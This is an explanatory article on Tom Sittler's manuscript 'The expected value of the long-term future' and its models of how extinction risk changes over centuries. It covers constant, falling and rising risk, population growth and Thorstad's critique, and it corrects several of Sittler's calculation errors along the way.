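# Tom Sittler's models of extinction risk over time in "The expected value of the long-term future"

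## The paper and its basic model

Longtermism is the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very long-term future. One common argument for it starts from the number of people who might one day live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ human beings. Extinction in the near future would prevent all of those lives. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would therefore save 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) lives in expectation, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. On this reckoning, hardly any other use of the same money would do nearly as much good.

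In *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018), Sittler built a small mathematical model to find out which factual assumptions this argument needs. The gain from making this century safer depends heavily on how extinction risk changes over time. Extinction risk here means the chance that humanity dies out in a given century, provided it has survived until then. If that chance stays the same forever, the gain is modest, even if humanity can expect a long future.

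Sittler had two earlier positions in mind. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that the most important thing, in expectation, is to do what is best for the path our descendants follow over the next millions to trillions of years. Beckstead called this his "Main Thesis", and Sittler calls it the long-run importance thesis. Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together these give at least a one in 10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, which is worth at least 10 billion years in expectation.

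Bostrom's more specific rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone can accept Beckstead's thesis but reject Maxipok if they think, for instance, that better values or institutions would do more for the far future than a lower risk of existential catastrophe.

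### Origin and versions

The paper is an unpublished manuscript of about fourteen pages. An online bibliography lists it as Adamczewski (2017), *The expected value of the long-term future*, posted on the blog Fragile Credences on 28 December 2017. Within days, readers were commenting on a draft dated 30 December. Two later versions are dated 2 January and 24 January 2018, and the model is the same in both.

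Sittler and Adamczewski are the same person. The manuscript has "Thomas M. Sittler" on its first page and cites an earlier article, *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals*, by Sittler-Adamczewski, then at the University of Oxford. Later writers mostly call him Adamczewski. For example, a forum summary of David Thorstad's paper "High risk, low reward" attributes the model to Ord and Adamczewski.

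Sittler took his treatment of extinction risk from an unpublished 2014 report by the philosopher Toby Ord, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, which he cites as a personal communication. Ord's abstract already contains the main finding, that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". When a reader of the forum post announcing the paper, also titled *The expected value of the long-term future*, asked whether there were any earlier quantitative models, a respondent said Ord's was the only one they knew of. Sittler added a broader framework that includes population and quality of life as well as survival.

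### The trivial model

Informal versions of the argument tend to rest on a very short formula, which Sittler, following Ord, calls the trivial model:

V = (1 − R)A

Here V is the expected value of the future, A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential, and R is the total risk that extinction prevents this. Beckstead expressed the same idea when he wrote that an existential risk of x% reduces the future's expected value by x%. If A is immense, then even a tiny reduction in R is worth an immense amount.

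Sittler rejects the formula for several reasons. A makes no allowance for partial success. A civilisation that flourished for 1,000 centuries and then died out might not have reached its full potential, but it would clearly have been better than nothing. Even if success were all or nothing, R would be very hard to estimate, since it covers every danger between now and a risk-free utopia. Our influence over R would be even harder to estimate.

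R is the risk over all of the future, which is easy to confuse with the risk this century. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next five centuries and is completely safe afterwards. Its chance of surviving is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so R is about 67%. A project that halves this century's risk raises the chance of survival to 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 37%, a gain of roughly 4 percentage points. Someone who mistook this century's 20% for R would think that the project had reduced R from 20% to 10%, a gain of 10 points, which is nearly two and a half times the actual gain.

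The all-or-nothing picture has defenders, including Bostrom. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, discusses his suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would drift towards the best possible course. If so, nearly every future would be close to either the maximum or zero, and ignoring partial success would make little difference. The article replies that a stable world dictatorship could end up with almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. That seems a good reply, and it leaves a wide range of middling futures that the trivial model can't represent.

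### The basic model

Sittler's replacement adds up the future one period at a time. He starts with a single possible world, w, meaning one complete way that history could go. Let N_w(t) be the number of morally relevant beings alive at time t in that world, and Q_w(t) the average value of their lives at that time. The value of the world is then

V_w = ∫ N_w(t) Q_w(t) dt

where N_w(t) drops to zero for good once humanity is extinct. Since nobody knows which world is the actual one, Sittler averages over all of them. He also switches from continuous time to discrete periods, and suggests centuries because the risk per century is large enough to think about. This gives the basic model:

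V = Σ P(t) N(t) Q(t)

The sum runs over every century from the first onwards. P(t), the survival probability, is the chance that humanity reaches the end of century t. N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings in that century, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives, both conditional on humanity reaching it. Q(t) covers one period of life, so when the periods are centuries, it is the value of a century-long life.

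To find P(t), multiply together the chances of surviving each century so far. If r₁ is the extinction risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on, then

P(t) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_t)

In an invented example, the future lasts at most three centuries, with extinction risks of 10%, 20% and 50% in the first, second and third. Population is in billions, and a Q of 1 is the quality of an average life today.

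| Century | Risk | P(t) | N(t) | Q(t) | P(t) × N(t) × Q(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 10 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 10 | 2 | 7.2 |

The total, V, is 21.6 billion century-long lives at today's quality. Humanity will probably not survive to the end of the third century, but that century contributes as much to V as the first because the people in it would be more numerous and twice as well off.

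The expected duration, D, is the sum of the P(t) column alone, which is 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.36 = 1.98 centuries. Averaging the number of centuries humanity completes gives the same answer, counting a century that ends in extinction as zero. In this example, humanity has a 10% chance of completing no centuries, an 18% chance of completing exactly one, a 36% chance of exactly two and a 36% chance of all three, so the average is 0.18 + 0.72 + 1.08 = 1.98.

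The example also shows why near-term risk is special in the model. The factor (1 − r₁) appears in every P(t), so cutting the first century's risk from 10% to 5% raises every row of the table by the same proportion and increases V from 21.6 to 22.8. Cutting the third century's risk by the same five points affects only the last row and adds 0.72 to V.

Adding up the value of centuries is a moral choice as well as a mathematical one. Sittler describes his standpoint as totalist, consequentialist and welfarist, meaning that he judges outcomes by the total amount of wellbeing in them. A forum commenter pointed out that the welfarism is not really necessary, since Q could also measure how free or how virtuous people are. The adding up is harder to give up. Beckstead had spelled out what it requires, including that a century's value does not depend on when it occurs or on what happens in other centuries.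 He defends the second of these conditions with a story in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid deflection system, mainly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that life on Earth was planted by a vast and happy civilisation in an unreachable part of the universe. Beckstead thinks it would be odd to conclude that the system matters less because so much good has already happened elsewhere. Sittler's sum does not suit anyone who thinks extra flourishing is worth less when there has already been plenty.

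### Extinction, small futures and bad futures

"Existential risk" covers several bad outcomes, and the basic model has a separate term for each. Extinction lowers P(t). A failure to spread beyond Earth leaves N(t) smaller than it could have been. A permanent, repressive world government lowers Q(t), perhaps below zero, in which case a longer future could be worse. Sittler therefore uses "extinction risk" rather than "existential risk" when he means P(t).

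In the three-century example, halving P(3), N(3) or Q(3) would have the same effect, a loss of 3.6 billion lives' worth of value. But keeping the terms separate matters a great deal when a policy raises one and lowers another. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving, free civilisation has a value of 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it 95. Under maxipok, accepting it would still be the better choice, and a model that tracked only survival would have the same fault.

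### The independence assumptions

The basic model multiplies three averages, but the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages. Sittler makes two simplifying assumptions to treat them as equal, and both are open to doubt.

Sittler assumes that the number of people alive in a given century does not depend on whether extinction is close or far off. He concedes that complete independence is unrealistic but finds approximate independence plausible, with the clear exception of space settlement. If humanity lived around many stars, a disaster in one place would no longer threaten everyone, so the futures with the largest populations would also be the safest. The commenter who raised the point about welfarism, an employee of the Foundational Research Institute, thought this scenario fairly plausible.

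Sittler says the link between size and safety makes the future more valuable than the basic model implies. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that in half of all possible worlds humanity settles other stars, has a population of 100 billion and has a 90% chance of reaching some distant century. In the other half it stays on Earth, with 10 billion people and a 10% chance. Multiplying the average chance of survival (50%) by the average population (55 billion) gives 27.5 billion. Multiplying chance by population in each kind of world, then averaging the results, gives 45.5 billion.

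His definition of N(t), applied strictly, avoids this error. N(t) is the expected population *if humanity reaches century t*, and nine in ten of the worlds that get there are settled ones. That makes N(t) 91 billion, and half of that is 45.5 billion, the correct figure. But the formula can still misstate the value of reducing risk. Suppose a project raises the Earth-bound worlds' chance of survival from 10% to 20%. Overall survival rises by 5 points, so the formula gives a gain of 5% of 91 billion, or about 4.6 billion people. The correct gain is 0.5 billion, because the worlds the project saves are the ones with small populations. So a link between population and safety can make the expected future larger while making a given safety project much less valuable than the formula suggests.

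Sittler's other assumption is that population and quality of life are independent across possible worlds. The same commenter, reading the draft of 30 December, objected on the forum that one cannot multiply expected numbers by expected average quality, because the average quality in a larger world ought to count for more. The objection is algebraically correct, and the difference can change the sign of the result. Take two equally likely worlds, one with 100 billion people whose lives have a value of −1 and one with 10 billion whose lives have a value of 3. The average population is 55 billion and the average quality is 1, so the product is +55 billion. The true expected value is half of −100 billion plus half of 30 billion, or −35 billion.

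The January versions assume independence, which makes the multiplication valid, but Sittler doubts the assumption. Advanced technology would probably support more people and give better lives to those who control it, so he expects large populations and high quality to go together, at least if most future beings have access to the technology. In that case the basic model undervalues the future, though it could overvalue the future if most of those beings are powerless.

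Taking the average at the end avoids the problem. In a later framework, set out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord first calculates the value of each possible course of history, as its average value per year multiplied by its duration, and only then assigns probabilities to those courses. This approach preserves any correlation between a future's size, safety and happiness, but it has no short formula. Sittler saw that dropping independence would make the model much more complex, and suggested using a computer simulation. His results about survival and duration do not need one, and neither objection affects them, because P(t) and D do not include population or quality.

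## If extinction risk stays constant

The simplest path for extinction risk is a flat one. Sittler gives every century after this one the same risk, r, and keeps this century's risk, r₁, separate because it is the only one that a project with temporary effects can change. To reach the end of century t, humanity must survive this century and then t − 1 more, so

P(t) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r)ᵗ⁻¹

The expected duration is the sum of P(t) over all centuries:

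D = (1 − r₁)[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …]

The series in brackets is geometric and adds up to 1/r, which gives

D = (1 − r₁)/r

If the risk is 50% in every century, including this one, D is 0.5/0.5, or one century. If the risk is 1%, D is 0.99/0.01, or 99 centuries, because extinction comes in the 100th century on average, after humanity has completed 99.

Those 99 centuries are an average over futures of very different lengths, and Sittler misstates how much the shorter ones contribute. He writes that half of the expected duration comes from worlds in which civilisation lasts 69 centuries or less. His footnote reaches this figure by adding up P(t) for the first 69 centuries, but that sum also includes the first 69 centuries of longer-lasting worlds, such as one that lasts 1,000 centuries. The correct conclusion is that half of the expected duration falls within the first 69 centuries, counting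 all worlds regardless of how long they last.

Humanity has a 0.99ᵏ × 0.01 chance of completing exactly k centuries, so that possibility adds k × 0.99ᵏ × 0.01 to the expected duration, D. About half of all worlds end within 69 centuries, but they account for only about 16% of D. Worlds that end within about 167 centuries account for half of it. The correction therefore makes the relevant horizon about 2.4 times longer, as it does for any small r. It doesn't change Sittler's broader point that, unless r is extremely low, this model is not about the next billions of years.

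### Reducing this century's risk

A long expected future is one thing, and a large gain from protecting it is another. Suppose that r₁ = r, and that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, while leaving later centuries alone. Then

D = (1 − (1 − f)r)/r = 1/r − 1 + f

Without the project, D would have been 1/r − 1, so the project adds exactly f centuries, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected duration, and removing it entirely adds a century.

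The project prevents extinction with probability f × r. If it does, humanity gets the rest of this century plus an average of (1 − r)/r centuries afterwards, or 1/r centuries in total. The gain is the probability multiplied by this total, so r cancels, leaving f centuries. The table shows this calculation for a project that halves the risk.

| Risk per century | D without the project | Chance that the project saves humanity | Centuries gained if it does | Expected gain |
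|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

Sittler quotes an earlier passage in which Ord explains the result in the same way. If the risk is high, there isn't much future to save, and if it is low, nobody can make a large absolute difference to the chance of getting that future, with "no sweet spot between these extremes". Ord adds that half a century of civilisation may be very valuable, but that the benefit is not out of proportion to the effort. Halving the risk might require people to give up new technologies or live with much stronger security and surveillance.

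Bostrom valued a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction at 100 trillion lives. But if the risk is 20% in every century and the population stays at 8 billion, the same reduction adds five billionths of a century to humanity's expected future, which is worth 40 century-long lives. If the risk is 1%, it is worth 800 such lives.

The philosopher David Thorstad has since built a wider argument on this result. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) calls the constant-risk model the Simple Model, and a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Thorstad challenges two beliefs that often go together: that existential risk is very high, say 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the Simple Model, halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk,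 so the high risk does not support the high value, though people tend to assume it does.

Thorstad gives the example of a project that removes one trillionth of this century's extinction risk. The project is worth one trillionth of a century of human existence, which is less than one year of one person's life if the population is 8 billion. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily be worth more.

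### Percentage points and the figure of fifty centuries

*High risk, low reward* points out that comparing equal absolute cuts, instead of proportional ones, weakens the case for reducing risk for those who think the risk is high, because each percentage point they remove is worth less. Someone might think absolute cuts are the fairer comparison, since going from 20% to 10% removes ten percentage points of risk and going from 2% to 1% removes only one. From the formula for D, an absolute cut adds the size of the cut divided by r. Going from 20% to 19% therefore adds 0.01/0.2, or 0.05 centuries, while going from 2% to 1% adds half a century.

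Sittler also starts with absolute cuts, and he makes a slip that exaggerates the contrast with his final result. He writes that if r = 1%, halving this century's risk would increase the expected duration by fifty centuries. He then considers proportional cuts, finds that halving the risk adds only half a century, and calls this "dramatically lower" than the earlier estimate.

But when r = 1%, each percentage point of risk removed from this century adds one century, so halving the risk adds half a century on either way of measuring. To gain fifty centuries, a project would have to remove fifty percentage points, which is possible only if this century's risk is at least 50%. With r₁ = 50% and r = 1%, removing this century's risk entirely would raise D from 50 to 100, but the risk would no longer be constant, since it falls from 50% to 1% after this century. Sittler's companion example, in which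 halving a 50% risk adds one century, has the same fault. Halving that risk adds half a century, and removing it entirely adds one. The Sittler manuscript of 24 January repeats both mistaken figures.

The slip matters because it obscures why the result is modest. Sittler attributes the result to diminishing returns, the idea that a percentage point of risk is harder to remove when few are left. That idea is plausible, but the limit of one century doesn't depend on it. If this century's risk, r₁, can differ from the risk in each later century, r, then cutting r₁ by a proportion f adds f × r₁/r centuries. Even a project that abolished this century's risk at no cost could add no more than r₁/r centuries, which is one century when the two risks are equal. If every century is worth the same, a temporary cut can produce a very large gain only if this century is far more dangerous than later ones.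 Believers in the time of perils hypothesis think it is. They expect today's danger to pass before long, after which humanity will be almost completely safe for good.

Diminishing returns affect how close anyone can get to the limit. Ord suggested that halving the risk is about equally difficult whatever its starting level. A commenter on Sittler's forum post pointed out that this doesn't fit with treating each unit of f as equally hard to achieve, which would make going from no cut to a 50% cut as hard as going from a 50% cut to complete safety. On Ord's assumption, the second step would take an endless series of halvings. Counting from the original risk, the first halving would add half a century, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, each for about the same effort.

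### Cuts that last

So far, the model assumes that the project reduces extinction risk in only one century. Some measures might reduce risk for longer, and Sittler reports several possible examples from Ord. Countries developed arms control methods to survive the rise of nuclear weapons, and some of those methods might work against other dangers. Early work on the concept of existential risk should help later generations set priorities. Stable institutions for dealing with new risks could be useful for a very long time. The forum commenter gave the example of building up the United Nations.

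Suppose that a measure cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century from now on. The risk per century becomes (1 − f)r, and the formula for D becomes

D = (1 − (1 − f)r)/((1 − f)r) = 1/((1 − f)r) − 1

Subtracting the original 1/r − 1 gives the gain:

1/((1 − f)r) − 1/r = f/((1 − f)r)

Permanently halving a 10% risk adds 10 centuries to D, raising it from 9 to 19, while a temporary halving adds only half a century. Unlike the gain from a temporary cut, the gain from a permanent one depends on r, and it has no upper limit as f approaches 1. Sittler describes the effect of f as quadratic, but it is steeper than that. If r = 10%, a permanent cut of 90% adds 90 centuries, and a cut of 99% adds 990.

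If the risk is high, though, realistic permanent cuts are still worth rather little. Thorstad calculates in *High risk, low reward* that when r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper adds that permanently lowering the risk to a particular level is worth about the same wherever it starts. Reaching 0.1% adds 995 centuries if the risk was 20% and 950 if it was 2%, but it requires removing 99.5% of the risk in the first case and 95% in the second.

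Thorstad also doubts that any measure could last long enough. He accepts that an international institution founded today might reduce risk for several centuries. But removing all risk for the next N centuries adds exactly N centuries to the expected duration, so a few centuries of safety are not worth vastly more than one. He finds it hard to believe that today's institutions, or their successors, will still exist in millions of years.

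This objection is stronger than it may look, because no measure can add more time than it lasts. Even complete safety for N centuries adds only N centuries. To add a million years to humanity's expected duration, a project must keep working for at least a million years. When risk is high, a measure can achieve most of its potential value in much less time, but that value is smaller. For example, halving a 10% risk per century for 45 centuries adds nine of the ten expected centuries that a permanent halving would add.

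*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to cuts in risk lasting any number of years. His constant-risk figures correspond to a risk of about 0.22% per year, or 20% per century. He considers an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. This adds about 53 minutes to humanity's expected duration if the effect lasts one year, 1.7 days if it lasts 50 years, and about 16 days if it lasts 2,000 years. The 2,000-year effect lasts 40 times as long as the 50-year one but adds only about nine times as much, because humanity may well go extinct before the later years of protection.

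Muñoz Morán suggests that effects will rarely last more than 50 years, because political and technological changes would weaken them and someone else would probably have done something similar soon anyway. This is a hypothesis, and he has no data for it. The asteroid shield he mentions elsewhere in the report would be an exception, since it could work for thousands of years. But his point about other people's actions applies even to a measure that never wears out. If a later generation would have built the same shield in 200 years, building it today adds only 200 years of protection.

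Sittler's treatment of future generations runs into the same problem. Following Ord, he suggests that if reducing extinction risk is clearly worthwhile, people may eventually take it up systematically, whatever we do now. He counts their efforts as an increase in f in later centuries. The forum commenter replied that f was supposed to measure what *we* can change, and that reductions which would happen anyway belong in the baseline risk. That seems right, and it makes some of our options more valuable and others less. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and later generations will halve it to 5% without our help. Halving this century's risk now adds a full century instead of half of one, because there is a longer future to protect. But a permanent measure that only halved the risk, as later generations would have done anyway, would add nothing beyond its effect this century.

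### Growing populations

Everything above counts centuries as if they were all worth the same. If later centuries hold more people, surviving to reach them is worth more. Sittler lets the population grow by a fraction p every century, so that N(t) = N(1)(1 + p)ᵗ. Allowing for the chance of extinction, the expected population in century t is

P(t)N(t) = (1 − r₁(1 − f))(1 − r)ᵗ⁻¹ N(1)(1 + p)ᵗ

An interesting case is the one in which growth exactly offsets the risk, so that (1 − r)(1 + p) = 1. The growth this requires is not outlandish by recent standards. Even with a risk of 50% per century the population would only have to double each century, and it more than tripled over the last one. In this case every century contributes the same amount to the total, however distant it is, and over n centuries a proportional cut f in this century's risk adds

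n × f × r₁N(1)/(1 − r)

Sittler's worked example assumes a risk of 10%, which requires growth of one-ninth, or about 11%, per century. The growth continues for 15 centuries, until the population is about 4.9 times its present size, which he thinks the Earth alone could perhaps sustain. He concludes that halving this century's risk would create the equivalent of about 25/3, or 8.3, centuries of civilisation at the current population, which he converts to 6.3 trillion life-years.

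These figures are ten times too high. Sittler's general formula contains the factor r₁, which is 0.1 here, but he leaves it out when he puts in the numbers. The correct gain is 15 × 0.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.83 centuries at the current population, which is roughly 0.6 trillion life-years. His 24 January version has the same error.

Sittler uses the example to argue that, if the risk over the next few centuries is not too high, reducing it could be a top priority even if humanity never settles space. With the corrected figure, the example gives this claim little support. Halving the risk adds half a century when the population is constant, and fifteen centuries of growth on Earth raise that to only 0.83 of a century. If the population then stayed at its new level for as long as humanity survived, the centuries after the 15-century cut-off would add another 0.5, for a total of 1.33 centuries.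 Reducing extinction risk might still be a top priority without space settlement if someone found a cheap enough way to do it, but growth on this scale barely changes the case.

Exponential growth that never stopped would make the total in Sittler's example grow without limit, since each century would add the same amount. He rules out such growth because a civilisation expanding through space in all directions fills a sphere, so in the long run its population can grow at most with the cube of time. Thorstad is just as sceptical. *High risk, low reward* calculates that if income per person started at $12,000 and grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

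Thorstad therefore considers slower kinds of growth. He looks at the value of a whole century, which could rise because there are more people, or because people are better off or live longer. If the present century has value v, then with linear growth the following centuries are worth 2v, 3v, 4v and so on. With quadratic growth they are worth 4v, 9v and 16v, and with cubic growth 8v, 27v and 64v.

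Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The value of the whole future, V, is proportional to that chance, so it increases by a fraction fr/(1 − r). For linear growth, V = v(1 − r)/r², and the gain is fv/r. For quadratic growth, V = v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³, and the gain is fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives Thorstad's figures, in multiples of v, for a project that cuts this century's risk by 10%, with the constant-value case added for comparison.

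| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

If value grows over time, the project is no longer limited to the value of one century, and it can be worth enormously more when risk is low. Its value now also depends on the level of risk. Under linear growth, the project is worth 100 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%. Under quadratic growth, it is worth about 11,000 times as much. The faster value grows, the more of it lies in distant centuries, and if risk stays high, humanity is very unlikely to survive that long. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth less than five times the present century, even under quadratic growth.

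The cubic figure for a 20% risk, about 60 centuries' worth of value, is harder to call modest. But it assumes that growth begins at once, making the next century worth eight times this one. Thorstad notes that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that cubic growth would need a civilisation determined to settle space in every direction for many centuries. He adds that any delay in expanding reduces the gain. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of surviving to begin an expansion a thousand years from now.

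## If extinction risk falls or rises

A temporary cut in risk can gain much more than a century only if later centuries are safer than this one. Beckstead thought it overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting a billion years below 1% or above 99%, because we know so little about future risks and how people will prepare for them.

Sittler replies that a much lower figure for the chance of surviving a billion years can be reasonable. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive every one of them. Even if the risk were only one in a million per century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.999999 to the power of ten million, or about 1 in 22,000. A constant risk would have to be about one in 2.2 million per century to leave a 1% chance of survival.

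This reply does not show that the expected future is short. At a constant risk of one in a million per century, D is 999,999 centuries, or about 100 million years. Beckstead's 1% chance of a billion years guarantees an expected duration of at least 10 million years. So someone could think his 1% is far too high and still expect a future longer than 10 million years. But because the risk is constant, removing this century's risk would add only one century to the expected duration. The value of reducing risk now depends more on whether the risk will later fall than on the odds of lasting a billion years.

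### Few causes or a bottomless urn

Sittler argues that constant risk is implausible if a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, produce most of the risk. If those causes kept the risk at 10% per century, humanity's chance of surviving another thousand centuries would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. Anyone alive at the end of that time could therefore be almost certain that people had dealt with the causes long before. The argument holds even if humanity will probably not survive these causes, because the risk in a given century is the chance of extinction *provided humanity has reached that century*.

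Constant risk makes more sense if technological progress is like drawing balls from an urn, a comparison made by Bostrom. White balls are beneficial discoveries, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a discovery that would very probably destroy civilisation. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. If the urn is bottomless, there are always new technologies to discover, and learning to handle existing technologies does not protect against the next one.

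But the urn produces a constant risk per century only if people draw from it at a steady rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "transition risk", which comes from developing new technologies, from "state risk", which comes from living with existing ones. A society that stopped inventing would face no more transition risk, but it would still face state risk from its nuclear weapons. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a similar distinction in a model of AI development. In this model, slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk but doesn't change the risk from the advances themselves.

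The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses the distinction to argue against assuming that the risk is constant. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% per year. At that constant rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which the post calls intuitively much too low. One reason it gives is that some dangers, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, may not persist once humanity has survived them.

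### Two routes to lower risk

There may be a limited number of technologies to discover. Ord uses "technological maturity" for a state in which humanity has developed all the major feasible technologies and survived their use. If humanity is likely to reach that state unless it dies out first, then surviving a billion years mostly means surviving each feasible technology, and there are far fewer of those than the ten million centuries in a billion years. There could still be enough technologies to make survival unlikely. In Sittler's example, 500 technologies each carry an independent 1% risk of extinction, so the chance of surviving them all is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

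The expected future can still be long despite those poor odds. If a mature civilisation could expect to last a million centuries, a 0.66% chance of becoming one would add about 6,600 centuries to the expected length of the future. Making one of the 500 technologies completely safe would add about 66 more centuries.

Extinction risk could also fall if humanity settled other stars, because a local disaster could then no longer kill everyone. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be one in ten billion. The remaining risk would come almost entirely from dangers that could reach every settlement.

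*High risk, low reward* argues that this route would help too little and too late. Settling other planets protects well against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A hostile AI or a group that could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered pandemic could probably reach Mars as well. Thorstad accepts that the distances between stars might protect a more widely scattered civilisation, but thinks such a civilisation is many millennia away.

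### The step-down model

Sittler represents all such routes by a single event at the end of century j, which lowers the risk from r to a new level, q, for good. If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of reaching the end of any century t from j onwards is

P(t) = (1 − (1 − f)r)(1 − r)ʲ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵗ⁻ʲ

Adding up P(t) over all centuries, including those before the drop, gives

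D = (1 − (1 − f)r) × [(1 − (1 − r)ʲ)/r + (1 − r)ʲ⁻¹(1 − q)/q]

The first term in the square brackets covers the centuries up to the drop, and the second covers everything after it.

In Sittler's example, the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. He gives the result as D ≈ 351 + 39f, but his formula mistakenly raises the final (1 − q) to the power j + 1. The correct result is D ≈ 354 + 39.4f, so the error makes little difference.

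Without the project, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving the ten dangerous centuries. If it survives them, it can expect another 999 centuries, and this possibility contributes 348 of the 354 centuries expected in total. Removing this century's risk entirely would add about 39 centuries, compared with about one if risk were constant. The project has a 10% chance of preventing extinction this century. If it did, humanity would have a 39% chance of surviving the nine remaining dangerous centuries, after which it could expect another 999.

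The table changes one input at a time.

| Early risk | Dangerous centuries | Later risk | D without the project | Centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 354 | 39.4 |
| 10% | 50 | 0.1% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 40 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 | One in a million | 349,000 | 38,700 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 913 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

A late drop in extinction risk adds little value because humanity will probably go extinct first. At a risk of 10% per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 0.5%. The level the risk drops to matters as much as the timing. A level ten times higher would remove most of the gain, and one a thousand times lower would multiply it by almost a thousand.

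The last two rows show that a given proportional cut is most valuable at an intermediate level of early risk, whereas Ord found no such level in the constant-risk model. If the early risk is very low, there is little danger to remove this century, and if it is very high, humanity will probably die out before the drop anyway. The gain is greatest when the early risk is about 1/j. That is 10% in this case, so Sittler's example happens to use almost the most favourable value.

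An earlier drop in risk would also help. If it came after nine centuries instead of ten, D would rise by about 38 centuries, almost as much as if this century's risk were eliminated.

### Rising risk

Extinction risk could also rise. Nuclear weapons have probably made it higher today than at any time since agriculture began, and more of the technologies we invent next may be capable of destroying civilisation. Sittler imagines that every civilisation eventually invents weapons that favour attack over defence so heavily that its destruction is certain. This would help explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

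The same formula covers rising risk if q is larger than r. Suppose the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 50% per century afterwards. D is then 6.2 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 0.69 of a century, less than under constant risk. Preventing the later rise, so that the risk stayed at 10%, would add 2.8 centuries, about four times as much as removing this century's risk.

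### Thorstad's case against a time of perils

People who think that extinction risk is high today usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. To conclude that risk will fall, these people need the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan thought that civilisations might commonly invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some would learn to control those means and become safe while others perished.

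Thorstad's model of the hypothesis is the step-down model in different notation. His table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk during the perilous period is 20%. The values are measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
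| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Sittler writes that the cut in risk is worth 160 centuries if the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%. His table gives 16 for that case and 160 only when the later risk is 0.01%, and the formula agrees with the table.

The figures support his conclusion that the perilous period must be short and the later risk very low. How short the period must be depends on how low the later risk is. If the later risk were one in a million, the same cut would be worth 16,000 centuries with a perilous period of two centuries, 288 centuries with one of twenty, and less than half a century with one of fifty.

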